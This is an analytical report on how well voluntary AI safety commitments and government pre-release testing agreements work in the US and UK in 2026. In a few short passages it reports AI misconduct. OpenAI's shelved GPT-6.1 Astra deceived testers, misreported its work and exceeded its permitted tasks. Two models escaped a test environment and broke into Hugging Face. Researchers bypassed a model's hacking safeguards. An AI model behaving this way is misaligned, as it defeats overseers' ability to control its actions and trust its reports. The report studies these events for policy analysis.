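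On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible".

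Competition was another reason Anthropic eased its policy. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also argues that if it stopped development and less careful rivals did not, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

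The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, a much more ordinary event. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firm. They still came to prefer the new policy because they think the company would probably never have paused. In their view, admitting this is better than keeping a promise nobody expects it to honour.

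Their argument reasonably defends Anthropic's candour, but it is discouraging for a government that relies on such promises. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the levels at which compliance would have been hardest. If the promise had been in a contract, the company would have needed the other party's agreement to drop it. The change is also in some tension with the Seoul commitment, although that commitment lets each company choose its own thresholds.

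Anthropic had made a similar revision before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The record of Anthropic's smaller failures comes from the company itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

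Outsiders know all this largely because Anthropic (2026) publishes every version of the policy with a log of changes. The new policy also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It kept its existing safeguards. By April it reported that it had met two of the goals, one of them to "launch" ambitious security research projects. That goal was easy to meet because it only required starting the projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

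### What Britain's memorandum with OpenAI has produced

Governments, too, can do little under a voluntary agreement. When Britain signed its memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail". Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* pointed out that the memorandum contained no measure of success and attributed this to its voluntary status. That doesn't follow, because the Seoul commitments were also voluntary but had a deadline.

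Valliance, an AI consultancy, later sent the technology department, DSIT, a freedom-of-information request asking which problems the government had prioritised under the deal, when the public might see some value, and how many projects had moved beyond experiments (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*). UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* reported the department's reply that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, said that public trust would erode if flagship partnerships showed no visible progress. His firm has a commercial interest in faster adoption of AI, but the department itself confirmed that it had run no trials.

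Also in March 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether it had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, named none in his answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. He referred to the published texts and gave examples of work in progress. Anthropic was developing an assistant for the government's website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. He added that, before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of weaknesses that UK AISI had helped to find.

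The Ministry of Justice example shows why it is hard to say what the memorandum has achieved. In October 2025 the ministry agreed to give civil servants access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) presented the agreement as building on the memorandum's momentum. But Kirkwood's *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the ministry signed after a successful pilot of its own and could have bought the software without the memorandum. DSIT's reply covers only trials under the memorandum, so it does not contradict the minister's examples. Neither party has broken a promise in the memorandum, which contains hardly any.

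The later memorandum with Google DeepMind is too recent to judge in the same way. In February 2026, two months after the government published it, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that work on many of its commitments was still in the "early phases" (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026).

### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also restrained themselves when no law required it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case linking a published policy to a delayed release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Under the company's safety framework, a model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI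 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September but limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI went further and shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

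In October, OpenAI executive Tom Duff Gordon gave British MPs a slightly different explanation. He said that the model "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. Refusing harmful requests is different from staying within a task, although a model could fail at both. Outsiders would need the test results and the pass mark to know which failure was decisive.

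On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the launch setbacks "costly" and said that no safety incident had caused the six-week training delay. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

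Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, so the written promise was a poor guide to what the company would do. The pause also has limits. Anthropic had released new models in the months before it, including updates to its most capable ones. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new model for research on later ones, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model to the public, but they generally can't see when a training run starts or whether staff wait the full 14 days.

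Britain had no formal role in the decision. When an MP asked whether ministers had discussed the pause with their American counterparts, the government mentioned a G7 meeting held three weeks before the announcement and said it was monitoring developments closely (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

These cases are good evidence that companies will sometimes stop without a legal order, but weaker evidence that they keep their promises to governments. Only the GPT-6 Astra delay followed from a threshold the company had published in advance. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 against an internal standard, and Anthropic acted when its policy no longer committed it to do so.

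### Reputation, commercial interest and the threat of law

Wang and colleagues' scores suggest that companies are most willing to do what helps them sell their products. All 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 fits this pattern to some extent. The company had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had released two other models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

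The effect of reputation is harder to assess. Williams and Freund argue that a public promise to pause made releasing a dangerous model riskier for the developer, because breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Dropping the promise openly had milder consequences. Some people lost trust in Anthropic, but investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading that November. Concern for reputation may do more to stop a company from secretly breaking a pledge than from publicly rewriting it.

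The timing fits fairly well with the idea that companies show more restraint when they face the threat of law. In February Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for weakening its policy. In July two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and officials and researchers began to call for stronger oversight. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's pause followed. Duff Gordon told the MPs that shelving GPT-6.1 was "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously", which suggests the company saw some political value in the decision.

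But more dangerous models and a real break-in came in the same months, and either might have made a careful company pause even without attention from politicians. Anthropic does not seem to have paused to avoid regulation, since in the same essay Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. A law that applied to every developer would also remove the disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

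Amodei has said he will extend the delay in training if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. By then his company will have been publicly listed for a few weeks, and its rivals may have released stronger models. Commercial interest alone would be a difficult way to explain a further delay then.

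## How government model-testing agreements work

The mandatory testing that Amodei called for would replace a system of voluntary agreements. CAISI has announced its agreements without publishing the texts, so outsiders have to work out the terms from press releases, letters from members of Congress and remarks by officials.

### The American agreements

NIST described the August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as frameworks for its AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

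The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed the institute's purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the institute to help American companies compete and to look for threats in foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI renegotiated the two memoranda to fit his instructions but has not announced which terms changed.

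CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported a spokesperson's statement that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued and "reflect updated MOUs". CAISI calls the three newer documents "agreements", which could mean anything from a memorandum to a contract.

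CAISI uses a firmer instrument, a cooperative research agreement, in its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership began in February 2025 and produced its first result in autumn 2026: DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The roughly 30 advanced models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually gave an answer even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale could publish these results more easily than a developer testing its own models could.

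On 11 May Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department had taken the May announcement offline without explanation. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article that also ran as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI security. The deletion did not by itself end the agreements, but it removed the main official description of what the companies had agreed to.

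### From handover to release

When one of the five companies finishes a new model, it first has to decide whether the agreement covers that model. The 2024 announcement does not define "major new models", so an outsider can't tell whether a smaller version or an update should go to the testers. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that the companies had not yet released. NIST did not list them, and the count may include tests done after release. CAISI also has not published how many models companies released without a test, so readers can't judge whether 40 is a lot.

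Next, the company hands over the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has not disclosed how many days it usually gets for testing or whether it receives the finished version. Both matter because a developer may keep training a model after testing starts, and the public might then get a model with abilities that the testers never measured.

Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's staff in testing models, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's 2025 instructions had put CAISI in charge only of unclassified tests. Some of the methods are public. In November 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things they couldn't do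 without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has the details. Outsiders can't see which tests CAISI ran on a particular American model or how the model scored.

CAISI then returns its findings to the developer. The May announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements", so the company apparently decides what to fix. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added separate classified tests of models' hacking abilities, under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA's director decides when to share those results with developers and researchers, according to a letter by Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). A company may therefore not learn everything the government has found about its model.

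Developers sometimes describe outside testing in a system card, the document they publish with a new model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. The article suggests that the British have been better at this testing. But CAISI may have found flaws that the government classified or that the companies chose not to mention.

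Finally, the company releases the model. CAISI can't approve or block the release, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the new models only days earlier. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June after 18 days of private negotiations. In Transformer's account, officials and business leaders with access to the president shaped the decision far more than CAISI's results did.

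The order had legal force because Congress had given the executive power over exports, not because of anything Anthropic had signed with CAISI. In a later letter, posted in August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked what authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model, how they record such requests, and what role CAISI and the other agencies play in these decisions.

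### Duties that the announcements do not mention

The two announcements are the best public evidence of what the companies agreed to. Neither describes a duty to submit every model, wait for the results, fix flaws or publish.

| Possible duty | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submit every model | Framework for access to "major new models" | Agreements "enable" testing before release |
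| Wait for the results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Repair flaws | Feedback on "potential safety improvements" | "Voluntary product improvements" |
| Publish the results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The texts of the agreements are unpublished and could include some duties that the press releases don't mention. A duty to repair flaws is the least likely, because officials called the improvements voluntary. A duty to wait for test results before release is harder to rule out, although officials would have had good reason to announce one. The American and British institutes published joint results for a version of Anthropic's Claude and for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, within weeks of each release. The early memoranda must at least have allowed publication, but it's unclear whether the companies could veto it.

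### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government.

According to people familiar with the matter, the officials' reason for the halt was that the government was still implementing the order. In a public statement, the White House praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not explain the halt. A plausible security argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help people misuse it. But some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing. They were also upset because they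 thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI continued to publish some assessments. In July it released one of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable model of that kind at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered another Chinese model. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, is therefore too sweeping in reporting that the centre "has ceased publishing essential safety research". Outsiders lack assessments of American models, which they would need to check American companies' claims.

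Congress began asking questions within weeks. On 26 June Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned businesses away from unsafe products through its reports on Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted announcement and the removal of two CAISI directors. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned it to study them.

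The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such letters. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests, on AI or other subjects, in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Individual members of Congress can't force an agency to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that power.

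### CAISI's independence

CAISI has also lost much of its leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST has since run CAISI as well.

In November AP reported that a White House office had become involved in CAISI's work. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report to the office informally. AP did not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions. The evidence is thin, since both sources were anonymous and had left the government. If the former officials are right, the arrangement would be hard to audit, because an informal instruction to delay or soften a finding might leave no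 document to request.

Critics told AP that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts $5 million a year that CAISI gets from a temporary loan. It reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

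A bipartisan bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios also told Congress that CAISI needs more money, mainly because private companies pay testing experts much more. Establishing CAISI in law might protect it better than the money would, because the executive can currently change its tasks without asking Congress.

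### Britain's access

UK AISI also tests models with developers' consent. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given it early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. That policy protects companies' launch plans, but it prevents the public from learning which developers have not given early access.

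UK AISI has published more than CAISI, including its findings on Mythos in April. In July it released test results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It tested them on standalone hacking exercises at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks against simulated computer networks. It didn't need a developer's permission because anyone can download the models. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research memorandum that also provides for joint publications. The first research subjects are monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI's effects on the economy.

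On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI, although American testers had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The company told the British that no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release two days later.

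On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two smaller GPT-6 models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share them with Britain until American testers had finished. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Britain still received GPT-6 Astra before the public did, so if the official is right, the Americans may have finished testing it early enough to allow that. British access now seems to depend on the White House as well as on the companies.

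The British government played down the loss. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test and said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. MPs struggled to get more information. In a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had not been confirmed for almost two months.

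### What the companies told MPs

De Zoete and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared before the committee on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence first about why they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The MPs asked what the companies would do if UK AISI or Britain's intelligence services warned them that a model was unsafe. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company would treat the warning as a top priority and investigate at once. If it controlled the model, it could pause training or deployment, or decide against a release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych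 modeli AI* reported that both said their power to shut a model down depends on who is running it, because other firms also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own infrastructure.

Anthropic said what it would do, which is a firmer promise than OpenAI's description of what it could do. But Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing, and neither company gave a deadline for its response. A warning is most likely to be disputed when the evidence is incomplete, as it often is with a new model. Such uncertainty was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause.

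De Zoete acknowledged that his institute could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. He said it does not certify models or give a verdict for or against release. Cat Little, the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office, which now oversees the institute, confirmed that the arrangement was voluntary for now.

The companies disagreed about whether safety rules should be binding. Booth-Smith said they should be mandatory. Duff Gordon wanted some legal requirements, starting with incident reports, and thought relying on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter did not endorse a binding framework and said his company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular industries, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron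 al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

### Whether voluntary terms produce more sharing

In early 2025 Dean Ball, who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government needs the ability to test for catastrophic misuse. He said the institute could play a "critical nonregulatory role" and wanted it to have more money. His argument is related to the idea that companies share more when they have no binding obligations.

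The evidence partly supports the idea that voluntary terms encourage sharing. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which they might hesitate to do if the results could lead to a fine. OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, so it evidently doesn't see the testers as a threat. But neither country has required such testing, so nobody can show that companies share more under voluntary terms than they would under a law.

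The opposite risk is that a company stops sharing models when it expects a bad result, but the public record contains no clear case of this. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British but gave it to American testers, so it wasn't avoiding government scrutiny altogether. The American government has restricted the flow of information more than companies have. It deleted the May announcement, stopped CAISI's publications on American models and reportedly asked companies to keep models from an ally. Outsiders might not hear about a refusal, though, because neither government publishes a list of models it requested but did not get.

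A law could require developers to notify testers of each new model and give them access for a minimum period before release, while leaving developers free to volunteer engineers, internal documents and model versions without safeguards. In November the Commons committee recommended something similar, with a new regulator that could delay or prohibit releases and UK AISI remaining a separate technical body, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating the two would only partly reassure companies, because the regulator would rely on UK AISI's evidence.

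A British law would also run into the problem that arose in September 2026. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the White House asked an American company not to share the model until the US government had finished its own tests, the company would have to delay the British launch or refuse the request.

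## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

In September 2026, American officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain until American testers had finished. Outsiders can't tell whether the request followed the review framework, because the White House has not published the text. The executive order that called for the framework, which Trump signed on 2 June, is public.

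### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare a voluntary framework and the classified hacking tests, which it calls a benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark concerns only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

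Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model early. The order requires this access to follow rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework.

In the text, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although journalists often describe it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can remain the only users. A developer could give a model to the government for 30 days and to the partners for another 60 without breaking any rule in the order, and might never release it to the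 public.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks objected, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause about licensing, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

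Under that clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This stops an agency from basing a licence on section 3, but not on another power. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. It also states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer couldn't sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 45 days.

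### What outsiders know of the framework

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended the 4 August briefing. Officials told them the text would stay private but planned a public event to promote the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the companies had seen a final text or a draft.

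Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed-source models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". The order, by contrast, refers only to a threshold for hacking ability and does not exclude open models. The next day, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were already considering extending the framework to open models.

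The White House declined to explain the secrecy to Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The Daily Signal reported two defences, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The order requires officials to classify the benchmark but doesn't mention whether they should publish the framework. Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmark, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the length of a review or the name of the official who runs it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The fact that the document may change also doesn't explain why officials could show it to selected companies but not to others.

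### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic and the government had already disagreed about a release in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of those safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

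At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. This was an "is informed" letter, which the department can send to a single company without first publishing a rule. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

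Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the government has not published its evidence. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

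Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex to his letter. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

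Anthropic also had to promise to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. DW reported that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises. Anthropic says it also promised earlier access for government testers, dedicated staff, and computing power for joint research.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic signed a contract. Yet breaking these promises could hurt it more than breaking most contracts, because the department could again use its export powers, without suing, to cut off the company's foreign customers and, in practice, everyone else. Outsiders, however, would struggle to check whether Anthropic had kept its promises. The company's public list does not specify the number of days for early access or the amount of computing power, and Lutnick's June letter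 mentioned "protocols and standards" without describing them.

### OpenAI's limited release and the trusted partners

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked, but did not order, OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

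OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order against Anthropic, by releasing the model to only about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which companies were taking part, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI announced a general launch on 7 July, after getting what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a "green light", and the model went on general sale on 9 July.

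The order contains no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Anthropic had already chosen partners for Mythos, but in practice a partner needed a place on Lutnick's list after 12 June, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Links with China seem to have been one consideration. Semafor reported that officials worried about a Mythos partner they thought too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. It is unclear whether this is now a rule, or whether allied governments can qualify.

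### The argument that this is licensing

Critics on the left and right describe the system as licensing under another name. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the case at length. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Their argument can be set out as follows:

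1. A developer needs a licence in practice if releasing a model without official approval is likely to bring a serious penalty.
2. The government can force a model off the market within hours, and has done so.
3. Developers know this, so they treat an official request as a condition of release.
4. Officials decide when the public can have a restricted model and who can use it until then.
5. The leading developers therefore need the government's permission to release their most capable models, whatever the order states.

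The definition of a licence is open to dispute, but what happens to a developer that refuses to follow the framework matters more than the label. Under an ordinary licensing law, releasing a product without permission is an offence, whereas a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) suggests that a company could release its model even if the 30 days ended in disagreement, but predicts that companies would fear the legal and financial consequences.

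The government's legal power to repeat what it did to Anthropic is doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that export controls did not cover using software remotely without receiving its code. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export control law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

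Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a similar doubt, because Fable's users receive answers but never the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities by training its own system on the answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because, under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though an expert might work out its source code.

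Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software with Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and asked for an injunction. The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion then dropped the case. No judge ruled on the order's legality, so the department could try the same method again, and a developer can't be sure that a court would stop it in time.

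The claim that developers treat requests as conditions rests on two companies. Anthropic refused to pause and lost both models for 18 days, while OpenAI agreed to a limited release and launched generally 13 days later. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is a reasonable inference, especially since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". But OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, writing that tests could not capture every way someone might misuse the model.

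The evidence that officials decide who can use a model, and when, comes mainly from June and July, before the framework existed. Outsiders have known much less since August. In September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, but it may have done so under its own safety policy rather than at officials' request. The request to withhold models from Britain suggests that officials still influence early access. The critics' case is strong for the summer's improvised reviews but unproven for the framework that replaced them.

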